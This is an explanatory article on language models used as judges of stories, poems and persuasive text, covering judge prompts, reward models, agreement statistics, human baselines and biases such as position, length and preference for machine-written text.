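# Language models as judges of persuasive and creative text, and their biases

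## How a language model is used as a judge, and how its verdicts are checked

A model judge is a language model used to score a text or to choose the better of two texts. Developers use model judges to compare successive versions of a chatbot, and researchers use them to grade short stories, poems, speeches and arguments, work that once needed paid human readers. Model judges are attractive because they read thousands of texts quickly and cheaply. But they may reward things that have no bearing on quality, such as a text's place in the prompt, its length or the name of its supposed author. The human ratings used to check them are also often unreliable.

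### What the judge receives and returns

The judge model receives a prompt made up of written instructions followed by the text or texts to be judged. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a typical prompt for comparing two chatbot answers. It instructs the model to be impartial, to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. The model must give a short explanation and then a verdict in a fixed format, with one letter for each answer and a third for a tie, so that a simple program can read the verdict.

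In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two texts and picks the better one or declares a tie. In pointwise scoring, it sees one text and returns a number, from 1 to 10 in the prompt that Zheng and colleagues used. Comparing each of n texts with every other takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so 100 stories need 4,950, or 9,900 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Pointwise scoring needs only 100 calls, but the scores are coarse, so two stories can both get a 7 even if most readers would prefer one of them side by side. Zheng and colleagues also expected scores to fluctuate more than preferences when the judge model changes. They converted the scores of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, into preferences and compared these with its pairwise verdicts. The two agreed in 97% of the cases where neither was a tie, but in only 70% when ties were included.

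Many prompts add a rubric, a description of what each score means. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) gave several models the same texts with increasingly detailed prompts. The simplest was only a request to rate a response's quality from 1 to 5. A more detailed one named a criterion, such as "logicality" for a story. The most detailed described every score, from 1 for a story full of absurdities to 5 for one that entirely obeys common sense. The researchers then measured how closely the models' scores tracked human scores, using a correlation from −1 to 1. Overall, the extra detail raised the correlation by at most 4%. Stories gained more than most other material. Between the simplest prompt and the full rubric, the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.34 on one story dataset and from 0.23 to 0.32 on another. A rubric may therefore be worth writing for fiction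 even if it does little for summaries, though the models tested are now old.

All of these are off-the-shelf judges, general-purpose models that do the job through a prompt alone. A reward model, by contrast, has had training on human preferences. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, trained several on 43,827 pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where members post stories in answer to a prompt and vote on them. One type, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, reads each story separately and gives it a number r. The gap between two such numbers stands for the probability that people prefer the first story:

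P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Equal scores give each story a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring story 73%, and a lead of two gives it 88%. The training penalty for each pair is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the story that people chose. The penalty is large when the model scored the wrong story higher, and training reduces it by raising the chosen story's score relative to the other's. A reward model of this type learns from pairs but scores texts one at a time, whereas a pairwise judge compares two texts directly. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for model judges, draws the same distinction. Fein and colleagues also trained a generative type of reward model, which reads both stories and writes "A" or "B".

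An off-the-shelf judge evaluates stories using its general training and the prompt. Fein and colleagues tried asking such judges about imagery and tension, and also tried just asking which story Reddit would upvote. A reward model is trained on a set of preferences, so its verdicts reflect the taste of whoever supplied those preferences.

### From chatbot answers to stories and arguments

Older automatic measures counted the words that a text shared with a reference answer. This makes some sense for translations but very little for stories, since two good stories on the same prompt may share hardly any phrases. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) gave language models the same instructions and questions that human raters get, along with 200 stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. Three certified English teachers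 rated the same stories. Chiang and Lee report that crowd workers in earlier research could not tell the two kinds of story apart, but the teachers gave clearly higher marks to the human-written ones. The two strongest models tested, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, also gave the human-written stories clearly higher marks, while two weaker models did not.

A month later Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on chatbot answers about as often as the experts agreed with one another. They had paid the experts, mostly graduate students, $20 for every 20 questions, so using a model instead offered an obvious saving. The practice spread quickly. Stories and arguments were natural candidates because grading them takes some kind of reader, whereas an ordinary program can check a sum or run a piece of code. *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (Chhun, Suchanek and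 Clavel, 2024) found that language models beat older automatic measures at ranking story-writing systems but explained their ratings poorly. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which compared 21 judges, up to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, called the use of models as judges the dominant way of evaluating language models.

### Why these texts are hard to grade

A model's verdict on a story can't be checked against an answer key. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports that studies in education find models come close to human marks on short answers, reading comprehension and essays where the criteria are explicit, but that researchers have looked much less at how well this carries over to open, interpretive writing. Success on questions with right answers is a poor guide to how well a model judges such writing. In the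 comparison by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 at matching human preferences between chatbot answers and twentieth at picking the objectively correct one.

Experienced readers also differ a lot in taste. When Chiang and Lee asked their three teachers to rate how enjoyable each story was from 1 to 5, all three gave the same mark to 9.5% of the human-written stories and 3.5% of the GPT-2 stories. Their agreement was barely above chance for the human-written stories and below chance for the GPT-2 stories. The average ratings still differed clearly, at 3.78 for the human-written stories and 2.59 for GPT-2's. Ratings from a few teachers can therefore show that one set of stories is better than another, but they give almost no reliable information about a single story.

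Arguments pose a further difficulty because they are written to change the reader's mind, and the grader is a reader. Zheng and colleagues encountered a similar problem with human experts. Whenever an expert's vote differed from GPT-4's, they showed the expert GPT-4's written reasoning. The experts called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to switch their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may help people judge better. That may be true, but they did not test equally fluent reasoning for the opposite verdict, so the 34% may include cases where GPT-4 persuaded experts without correcting a mistake.

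Studies of persuasive text may look at rated persuasiveness, which is how persuasive somebody says a text is, or measured persuasiveness, which is how much the text changed people's views or actions. To measure it, a researcher might ask people to rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100, have half of them read a speech about it and the other half read something unrelated, and then ask again. If support rises by 4 points among those who read the speech and by 1 point among the rest, the speech raised support by about 3 points. This is an average for the group, since nobody can observe what one reader would have thought without the speech. People can admire a speech without being persuaded, or change their vote because of one they found crude, so a judge's success at predicting ratings doesn't show that it can predict effects.

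### Reliability, validity and bias

A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict when asked again, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Reliability is easy to test by running the judge several times on the same texts and counting how often it repeats its verdict. The result depends heavily on the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the model's output. Norman and colleagues cite earlier tests in which verdicts repeated more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

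High reliability alone doesn't show that a judge is good, since one that always picked the text shown first would be perfectly repeatable but worthless. Norman and colleagues found a mild case of this in Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. It had the highest repeatability of any judge they tested for it (0.992, where 1 is perfect) and also the strongest lean towards one position.

Several judges can also share a fault. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three model judges with three human annotators on answers about European human-rights cases. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of raters and is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For ratings of how comprehensive an answer was, alpha was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the humans. But each judge correlated only weakly with the average human score,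 at 0.16 to 0.33. The paper concludes that the judges followed a pattern common to models rather than human judgment. That reading is fair, but the three humans barely agreed, so their average was a noisy target that even an excellent judge could not have tracked closely.

A judge is biased when its verdict changes with something that should make no difference. Disagreement alone does not show bias, since a reader who likes spare prose and a judge that likes lush prose can disagree without either being wrong. Position bias is a change in verdict caused by the order in which the texts appear. Length bias, also called verbosity bias, means that the judge favours longer text more than its content justifies. Self-preference means that a judge rates its own text above equally good text by others, whereas a preference for machine text favours model-written over human-written text, whichever model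 wrote it. Attribution bias is a change in verdict caused by a label that says who wrote the text. Prior-belief bias, which arises mainly with arguments, means that the judge rates an argument by whether it agrees with the claim, even when asked only how well the claim is argued.

Some of these biases are easy to detect without human ratings. If swapping the order of the texts or their labels changes the verdict, the judge is inconsistent. Length bias is harder to detect because a longer text usually contains more, which may be a good reason to prefer it. Self-preference is harder still because someone has to decide which texts are equally good.

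Human ratings can carry the same biases as model judges. The labels in LitBench come from Reddit votes, which Fein and colleagues filtered. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs with vote counts that were too close. They also kept only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later, so that it could not have led because it was visible for longer. Even then, the preferred story was the longer one in 65.25% of pairs. Longer stories on that forum may be better, or voters may be impressed by length, and the votes can't show which. Fein and colleagues then removed pairs until length did not predict the winner. A reward model they trained without this step learned to pick the longer story in most cases, and it would have scored well for doing so if tested on the uncorrected votes.

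### Agreement rate, kappa and rank correlation

The simplest check is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict:

p = (cases with the same verdict) / (all cases)

The trouble is that some agreement comes free. If people prefer the first text in 90% of pairs, a judge that always answers "first" agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts what chance would produce:

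κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here c is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater chooses each answer. For the judge that always answers "first", c is also 0.9, so kappa is 0.

In pairwise comparison the human labels are often split evenly, because researchers shuffle the texts or show each pair in both orders. Suppose that people prefer the first text in half the cases and that the judge picks it in a share s of them. Then

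c = ½ × s + ½ × (1 − s) = ½

whatever s may be, and so

κ = (p − ½) / ½ = 2p − 1

Kappa is then twice the accuracy minus one. A judge that is right 59% of the time scores 0.18, less than a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The two weakest off-the-shelf judges on LitBench, both small open models, were about this accurate, at 58% and 60%.

Raw agreement and kappa need to be compared with care, because they may treat ties differently. Norman and colleagues warn that 85% agreement on MT-Bench, the set of 80 chatbot questions that Zheng and colleagues built, amounts to a kappa of only about 0.48. They put chance agreement at about one third because there are three possible verdicts (first, second, tie). But with that figure, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. The discrepancy seems to arise because their agreement rate leaves out the cases where people called a tie, while their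 kappa counts them. A kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement with ties included, very near the 66% that Zheng and colleagues had found for GPT-4 on that basis. Raw agreement does overstate how well a judge performs, but most of the gap between 0.85 and 0.48 comes from the treatment of ties.

How often a model judge agrees with people also depends on how many labels it can choose from. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each chatbot reply. On replies where three or four of the five agreed, a model judge matched the majority label 38% of the time on a graded scale and 80% when there were only two labels.

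For pointwise scores an exact match is usually too strict, because raters use the scale differently. Rank correlation asks only whether two raters put the texts in the same order. Take five stories:

| Story | Reader's score | Judge's score | Reader's rank | Judge's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

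None of the scores match, so the agreement rate is 0, but the reader and the judge rank the stories similarly. Five stories make ten pairs, and the reader and judge order eight of these the same way, all except A with B and D with E. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs ordered the same way minus the number ordered differently, divided by the total number of pairs, which gives (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Spearman's rho uses the differences in rank, here 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. For n texts with rank differences d, rho is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), which gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Both measures range from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order), but they are not interchangeable. If the judge had instead moved the reader's favourite from first place to last and kept the other four in order, tau would be 0.2 and rho would be 0, because rho squares the rank differences, so one large difference lowers it more.

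Agreement with human raters also depends on whether the judge is ranking systems or individual texts. The model text-davinci-003 rated human-written stories higher on average, as the teachers did, but when Chiang and Lee compared the two sets of ratings story by story, tau ranged from 0.12 for grammar to 0.43 for relevance to the prompt. So a judge may be good enough to compare two story-writing systems over hundreds of texts but still be a bad choice for picking the winner of a competition. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that overall correlations give little information about whether a judge and human raters find the same texts hard to judge.

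### The human ceiling

A judge can't agree perfectly with people who disagree among themselves, so researchers decide how much agreement to expect by comparing the judge with a human rater, though it is easy to choose the wrong comparison.

Imagine that each pair of arguments has a version that people on the whole prefer, and that any one rater picks it 67% of the time, independently of the others. Two such raters agree when both pick it or both miss it:

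0.67² + 0.33² ≈ 0.56

Now take the majority vote of five other raters. At least three of the five pick the preferred version about 80% of the time (79.5%, by the binomial formula), because individual slips partly cancel out. A single rater therefore agrees with that majority

0.67 × 0.795 + 0.33 × 0.205 ≈ 0.60

of the time. Nothing about the rater has changed, only the yardstick, and the figure has gone from 56% to 60%. A judge exactly as good as one human would also score 60% against the majority. Anyone who set that beside the 56% between two humans would conclude, wrongly, that the judge had beaten people. A judge's agreement with a majority vote belongs next to a human's agreement with the same vote. A flawless judge, incidentally, would reach only about 80%, since the majority itself is sometimes wrong.

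Published figures can overstate a judge's lead over people when they compare its agreement with the human majority to the agreement between two individuals. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people and a model judge rated which of two arguments was more persuasive. Two people agreed 56.0% of the time, and the judge agreed with the human majority 72.0% of the time, which the paper describes as substantially above the human baseline. But the winning side received 65.2% of the human votes on average, so a person sided with the majority roughly that often. Measured against that figure, the judge's lead is about 7 points rather than 16. The lead may be slightly larger than 7 points, because each person's own vote counted toward the majority, which raises the human figure.

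In the field's best-known result, GPT-4 agreed with individual experts on MT-Bench 85% of the time, with ties left out, and experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, as Zheng and colleagues explain in an appendix. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of people agrees, while a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Experts agreed with the majority vote 90% to 91% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with it 85% of the time. The experts' figure may be somewhat inflated, if each expert's own vote counted towards the majority. GPT-4 was close to an expert on those questions, and probably a little below one.

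The calculation above assumed that raters share one taste but sometimes make mistakes. If raters never made mistakes, but 67% preferred one argument in every pair and 33% preferred the other, two raters picked at random would still agree 56% of the time, and the rest of the arithmetic would be the same. A researcher therefore can't tell from agreement figures alone whether raters are careless or consistently prefer different things. Asking the same raters again later would help, because only the careless ones would change their answers.

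When a model judge and a human disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which of them is wrong. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, point out that the model may be wrong, the human may be wrong, or the text and instructions may allow both readings. They took classification tasks from 14 political science studies, drew 100 texts for each, and had 13 models and three trained coders (themselves) apply the same written rules without conferring. Recent models agreed with the coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another, and the models tended to disagree with one another on the same texts as the coders did. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified a vague set of rules, agreement rose both among the humans and between humans and models, which suggests that much of the disagreement had come from the rules. Clearer rules can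 settle whether a text belongs in a category, which is what these tasks asked, but they can do much less to resolve a disagreement between two readers who understand the question and like different stories.

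## Comparisons with human readers: stories and poems

A direct way to compare a model judge with readers is to give it pairs of texts and count how often it picks the one people preferred. On LitBench, the set of Reddit stories, the best off-the-shelf judge picked the story readers preferred 73% of the time. On WritingPreferenceBench, a set of model-written texts that Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Correctness*, off-the-shelf judges averaged 54%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The two figures are compatible once we consider who wrote the texts and who supplied the preferences.

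### Choosing the better of two texts

The LitBench test consists of 2,480 pairs of stories, all posted since January 2023 and about 550 words long on average. Fein and colleagues showed each pair to ten off-the-shelf judges in both orders and averaged the results, so a judge gained nothing by favouring one position. They tried six prompts on 500 training pairs and kept the most accurate one for each family of models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most accurate judge at 73.1%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 71.0% and GPT-4.1 at 70.2%. The best reward models that they trained on Reddit votes reached 78%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.46 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

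The strongest reward model had 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small for a language model, but it was trained on the same forum's votes. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs, they noticed that the winning stories often had an unexpected twist or a surprising joke, while many losing stories felt dry or were hard to follow. A model trained on tens of thousands of such pairs can learn that a forum favours these endings, whereas Claude had only the prompt to guide it. Nobody asked individual readers to predict the votes, so there is no human figure to compare with the 73% or the 78%.

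Fein and colleagues also tested whether the reward model's scores matched human preferences for stories by language models. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used the reward model to pick the best and worst for each prompt. Then 46 crowd workers compared the two, with 10 to 13 people per pair. They chose the story the reward model scored higher 57% of the time and the other 41% of the time, a modest margin for the two extremes of such a large batch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was right about 73% of human-written pairs, did no better than chance on these. The comparison slightly favoured the reward model, since the pairs were those with the largest gaps in its own scores, and Claude may have detected little difference between the stories. The result still matters because developers mostly use judges to compare model-written texts.

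WritingPreferenceBench consists entirely of model-written texts. Ying and colleagues had 20 models write five responses each to prompts in 51 categories, from poems and scripts to product manuals. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clearly ignoring the prompt. Eleven trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. Pairs were eligible for the test if their scores differed by at least one point, and the test has 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones. Fourteen off-the-shelf judges averaged 53.9% accuracy across the two languages.

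Part of the distance between 73% and 54% arises from comparing the best judge on one test with the average judge on the other. The English results look like this when set side by side:

| Off-the-shelf judges | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench (English) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 67% | 55% |
| Best judge | 73% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 69% (Doubao-1.5-Pro) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% | 49% |
| o4-mini | 70% | 57% |

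The best judges are only about four points apart. But the two models that took both tests scored much lower on the second, so the choice of judges can't fully explain the difference in results.

Ying and colleagues conclude that models have mostly learned to detect errors, and that they struggle when neither text has any. This may be partly right, since people who post on Reddit differ enormously in skill, and a judge can get some LitBench pairs right by rejecting a story that makes no sense. Such easy pairs are less common when all the responses were written by language models and passed a filter for faults. But when Fein and colleagues read their 50 pairs, they found that grammatical errors and incoherence did not generally distinguish the losing stories, so spotting errors can't account for most of the judges' success on LitBench.

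The labels also differ. A winning LitBench story had at least 14 upvotes, and usually more, while three annotators decided each pair in WritingPreferenceBench. At least two of the three had to agree on which text was better. That excludes very few pairs, because two of the three will always agree unless somebody calls a tie. The required gap in scores does more to exclude doubtful pairs, but some labels probably still reflect the taste of two particular people. But there is a limit to how much this noise can explain, since one reward model matched the English labels 81.8% of the time.

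It is unclear what that reward model was responding to. Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length, yet the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are much closer, at 962 and 792, so a minority of very long texts accounts for most of the difference. The paper doesn't report how often the longer text was the preferred one, so it is hard to know how much of the 81.8% a preference for length could produce.

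OpenAI's o3 agreed with the annotators on 72.0% of the English poetry pairs and 21.7% of the English script pairs. These percentages imply agreement on about 18 of 25 poetry pairs and 5 of 23 script pairs. The difference is too large to be chance alone, though either percentage could easily be off by 15 points. Ying and colleagues take such differences as a sign that each model relies on brittle rules of thumb for each genre. But the judges showed a common pattern, since all 14 scored at least 50% on the English poems and 13 scored below 50% on the English scripts. Nearly every judge therefore tended to prefer the scripts that the annotators liked less, which suggests either that the judges share a taste or that the 23 pairs are unusual. The Chinese scripts support the second explanation, since 13 of the 14 judges scored above 50% on them, although there seem to be only 11 pairs.

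A judge with no idea which text is better should be right half the time. On the 600 Chinese pairs, o3 was right 42.0% of the time, which is too far below half for chance to be a likely cause. Perhaps o3 favored qualities that the annotators disliked. Position bias could also have produced the result if the annotators' preferred text appeared in one position more often than the other, and the paper does not describe how the texts were ordered.

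*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) had reported a similar pattern. It pooled five existing sets of writing preferences and found that most general-purpose models barely beat chance, while reward models trained for the purpose reached 74% accuracy. All the judges in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Still, the results show that a judge's accuracy on one set of stories poorly predicts its accuracy on another.

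### Whether written reasoning helps

Many judge prompts ask for an explanation before the verdict, on the theory that a model judges better after working through the question. The two pair tests gave opposite results on whether this helps. Fein and colleagues trained one generative reward model to answer "A" or "B" immediately and another to write out its reasoning first, using sample explanations from GPT-4.1. The version that answered immediately was 78% accurate, about the same as their best reward model. The version that reasoned first was 72% accurate, though another passage of the paper gives 74% for the largest version. Fein and colleagues suggest that reasoning adds noise to a judgment of narrative quality. Another possibility is that the reward model learned to argue like GPT-4.1, which was right on only about 70% of the test pairs. The off-the-shelf judges all wrote explanations,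 so the study doesn't show whether they would have done better without them.

Ying and colleagues conclude that judging subjective quality may require reasoning, because their most accurate model, a reward model called RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, writes out its reasoning before choosing. But the other two reasoning reward models they tested scored 62.5% and 56.8% in English, and one reward model that gives a score without reasoning reached 62.6%. The evidence for reasoning therefore comes from a single model, which may have had better training data or some other advantage. The results for reward models that don't reason also seem to contain a mistake. Two of them, made by different developers, have identical scores in all eight English genres, so the average for that group is doubtful. Among the off-the-shelf judges, reasoning made no consistent difference. The reasoning model o3 scored 48.1% in English,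 while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which does not reason at length, scored 68.7%.

The content of a judge's explanation is a poor guide to whether the verdict is right. Fein and colleagues compared features of the judges' explanations with the accuracy of their verdicts. Verdicts were right 14.8% more often when the explanation discussed the plot, but most other features had almost no connection with accuracy.

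### Scoring stories one at a time

Pointwise scoring lets a judge give every text top marks, which is impossible when it must choose between two texts, and a judge did this in a study from August 2026. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) used 100 human-written stories from r/WritingPrompts and 20 stories from each of five models, written in response to other prompts from the forum. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. A group of 115 people, including academics, students and people with no connection to a university, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without knowing who had written them.

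The judge was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. It received a definition of one quality and one story at a time, with a fresh prompt for each, because in early tests a judge that scored all 11 qualities together gave scores that were too much alike. The researchers ran the whole procedure three times. These are the average ratings for six of the qualities:

| Quality | Readers: human stories | Readers: model stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: model stories |
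|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

Readers rated the two sets almost equally. The difference was statistically significant only for elaboration and authenticity, where the model stories scored higher. The judge gave the model stories significantly higher scores on all 11 qualities. On six of them, including creativity and originality, it gave all 100 model stories a perfect 5, so a developer could not use those scores to tell which of the five models writes best.

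Tutone and colleagues found that the judge, Llama, preferred machine text. They call this a self-preference bias, although Llama had written none of the stories. The size of the preference is hard to measure because the judge's scores were already near the top of its scale. For creativity, the judge favoured the model stories by 0.10 of a point and the readers favoured them by 0.11. For novelty, the gaps were 0.70 for the judge and 0.15 for the readers. For surprise, the judge preferred the model stories, while the readers slightly preferred the human ones.

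The wording of the scale may have raised the scores. The prompt defined a 5 as "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence" of a quality. Any competent story gives clear evidence of fluency, even if it is no more fluent than most, so a judge that followed the definition literally could give many 5s. The study used only one judge and did not compare scales.

Two raters can rank stories in the same order but give different average scores, so Tutone and colleagues also compared rankings. They did this for the human-written stories, because identical scores can't be ranked. Kendall's tau between the judge and the readers was 0.31 for elaboration, the highest of the 11, and 0.23 for creativity. For surprise it was 0.01, so the judge's scores gave almost no indication of which stories had surprised people. The difference makes some sense, since detail is visible on the page, while surprise depends on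 what the reader expected to happen next. The judge's and readers' creativity ratings also seem to reflect different things. Readers' creativity ratings correlated with their ratings for novelty, originality and surprise, among others. The judge's creativity scores were most closely related to its elaboration scores and unrelated to its surprise scores.

Several features of the study would have lowered these correlations even for an excellent judge. Each story had only about 2.2 human ratings on average, too few to estimate reliably what readers in general think. Chiang and Lee's three English teachers hardly agreed about which stories were enjoyable, and Tutone's more varied group may well have agreed even less. The judge's scores for human stories were also bunched near the top, which left few differences to rank. Finally, 91% of the 115 raters were native Italian speakers, and the website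 offered each story in both English and Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human-written stories, so anyone who chose the Italian version read prose partly shaped by a machine. The study therefore gives good evidence that this judge inflates its scores and favours model stories, but weaker evidence about how badly it ranks human ones.

### Which readers to agree with

The readers in these comparisons so far have been Reddit voters, trained annotators and a mixed group of volunteers. These groups may have different tastes, so a judge that agrees with one may disagree with another.

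Literary experts have been the harshest judges of model fiction. In *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues took 12 stories from *The New Yorker*, summarized each plot in one sentence, and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each write a story from each summary. For each story, three experts, who were creative writing teachers, literary agents or trained authors, answered 14 yes-or-no questions adapted from a standard test of creativity. The professional stories did far better. When language models answered the same questions, their answers did not correlate positively with the experts'.

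In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) combined these data with four other collections, for a total of 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They turned each reader's ratings into preferences between pairs of texts and calculated how often the reader favoured the machine's. Business students reading film synopses did so 57.59% of the time. The figure was 22.95% for literature students, 13.12% for critics who compared GPT-4 with the Argentine novelist Patricio Pron, and 2.16% for the *Art or Artifice?* experts. Marco and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Porter and Machery in which ordinary readers preferred AI-generated poems to those of canonical poets such as Shakespeare.

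The fall from 58% to 2% can't be attributed to expertise alone, because the two groups judged different texts. The business students compared a small language model with average writers, while the experts compared chatbots with *New Yorker* writers, whom lay readers might have preferred too. To measure taste more directly, Marco and colleagues measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, vocabulary and shifts in mood. For each reader, they trained a small program to predict which of two texts that reader would prefer, and noted which features it relied on. They then sorted the readers into two groups using only this information, and one group was mostly lay readers and the other mostly experts. Sentence structure, readability and vocabulary mattered more for the lay group, while range of themes, rhetorical variety and changes of mood mattered more for the experts. However,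 the two groups had mostly read different texts, which could explain some of this difference.

A cleaner test gives the same texts to different readers. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, asked 60 people and 60 language models to write stories of about five sentences that included three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". After they removed stories of the wrong length, 431 remained. Two graduate students in psychology with creative writing experience served as experts and rated all of them. Lay raters, 96 in total, covered 273 of the stories, with five ratings for each. Three models, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4, also rated every story. The average creativity ratings, on a five-point scale, were as follows:

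| Raters | Human stories | Model stories |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Lay readers | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| Model judges | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The experts preferred the human stories by more than a point, while the lay readers preferred the model stories by about as much. The model judges also preferred the model stories, by a larger margin than the lay readers did. A researcher who checked these judges against crowd workers would therefore have found them broadly right about which group wrote better, even though they reversed the experts' ranking.

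The experts may have judged the models' stories more harshly than the other raters did partly because those stories resembled one another. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the models' stories, while the most common five-word phrases in the human stories appeared twice. Each expert read all 431 stories and could hardly miss the repetition. A lay rater, who read about 14, had little chance to notice it, and a judge shown one story at a time could not detect it. How far a story differed from others written with the same three words was by far the best predictor of the experts' ratings.

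The experts also correctly guessed who had written 94% of the stories, so a dislike of machine writing could have influenced their scores even though nobody had told them the authors. Lay readers guessed correctly 81% of the time and still rated the model stories higher, so recognising a machine's work does not by itself lead people to mark it down. With only two experts, neither a professional writer, the study can't show which explanation matters more.

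Lay readers in Ismayilzada and colleagues' study liked model stories far more than Tutone and colleagues' readers did. This may be because the human writers differed. Ismayilzada and colleagues recruited writers through a paid survey platform and gave them a set exercise, while Tutone and colleagues took stories from a forum where people write for pleasure. Any finding that people or judges "prefer AI stories" depends on which human writers the AI was compared with.

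In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes, imitated the style of 50 well-known authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task with the same instructions and sample passages. The writers, serving as the experts, and 131 lay readers then judged pairs of one human and one machine passage without knowing which was which. The writers judged one another's work, and three experts and five lay readers voted on each pair. By majority vote, the experts thought the human passage better written in 82.7% of pairs, and the lay readers in 44.0%.

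Chakrabarty and Dhillon then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the books of 30 living authors, one author at a time. Experts now preferred the machine's passage in 62.2% of pairs and lay readers in 68.9%, which narrowed the gap between the two groups from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés and ornate language by which experts had recognised machine prose. The experts had therefore probably disliked the standard models' style rather than machine writing as such.

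No model judged these passages, but a judge that always picked the machine's text would have agreed with the experts on 17.3% of pairs before fine-tuning and 62.2% afterwards. A judge's agreement with experts can therefore rise entirely because the texts have changed. If a model judge seems better on stories by newer models, the reason may only be that experts now share its preference for machine text more often.

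Experts have the practical advantage of agreeing with one another more than lay readers do. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study, kappa for writing quality was between 0.41 and 0.67 among experts and never above 0.22 among lay readers. In their written reasons, lay readers tended to praise a passage for flowing well or being easy to follow, whereas experts pointed to the narrator's voice or to particular images and sentences. One lay reader complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist famous for long sentences. Still, experts are not the correct standard for every purpose. A literary magazine would want a judge that agrees with experts, but a company that sells light fiction to a mass audience might do better with one that agrees with lay readers, even though it would need many more readers to check the judge because they agree so little.

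### Why agreement with itself is not enough

Agreement with human readers is expensive to measure, and some evaluations report the judge's consistency instead. *SAGE* (2026) reports more than 94% agreement between its own ratings. This shows that the ratings are consistent, but not whether readers would agree with them.

A judge can score very high on self-agreement simply by giving nearly everything the same mark. Imagine one that gives a 5 to 97% of stories and a 4 to the rest, and decides at random, each time it is asked, which stories get the 4. The chance that two of its ratings of the same story match is

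0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 0.94

so it agrees with itself 94% of the time and knows nothing about the stories. Llama came close to this in the study by Tutone and colleagues. It gave all 100 model stories a 5 for creativity in all three runs, which is perfect self-agreement, while readers saw plenty of differences between those stories. None of this shows that the ratings in *SAGE* are empty. To find out, somebody would have to look at how widely they are spread and compare them with the ratings of the readers they are supposed to stand in for.

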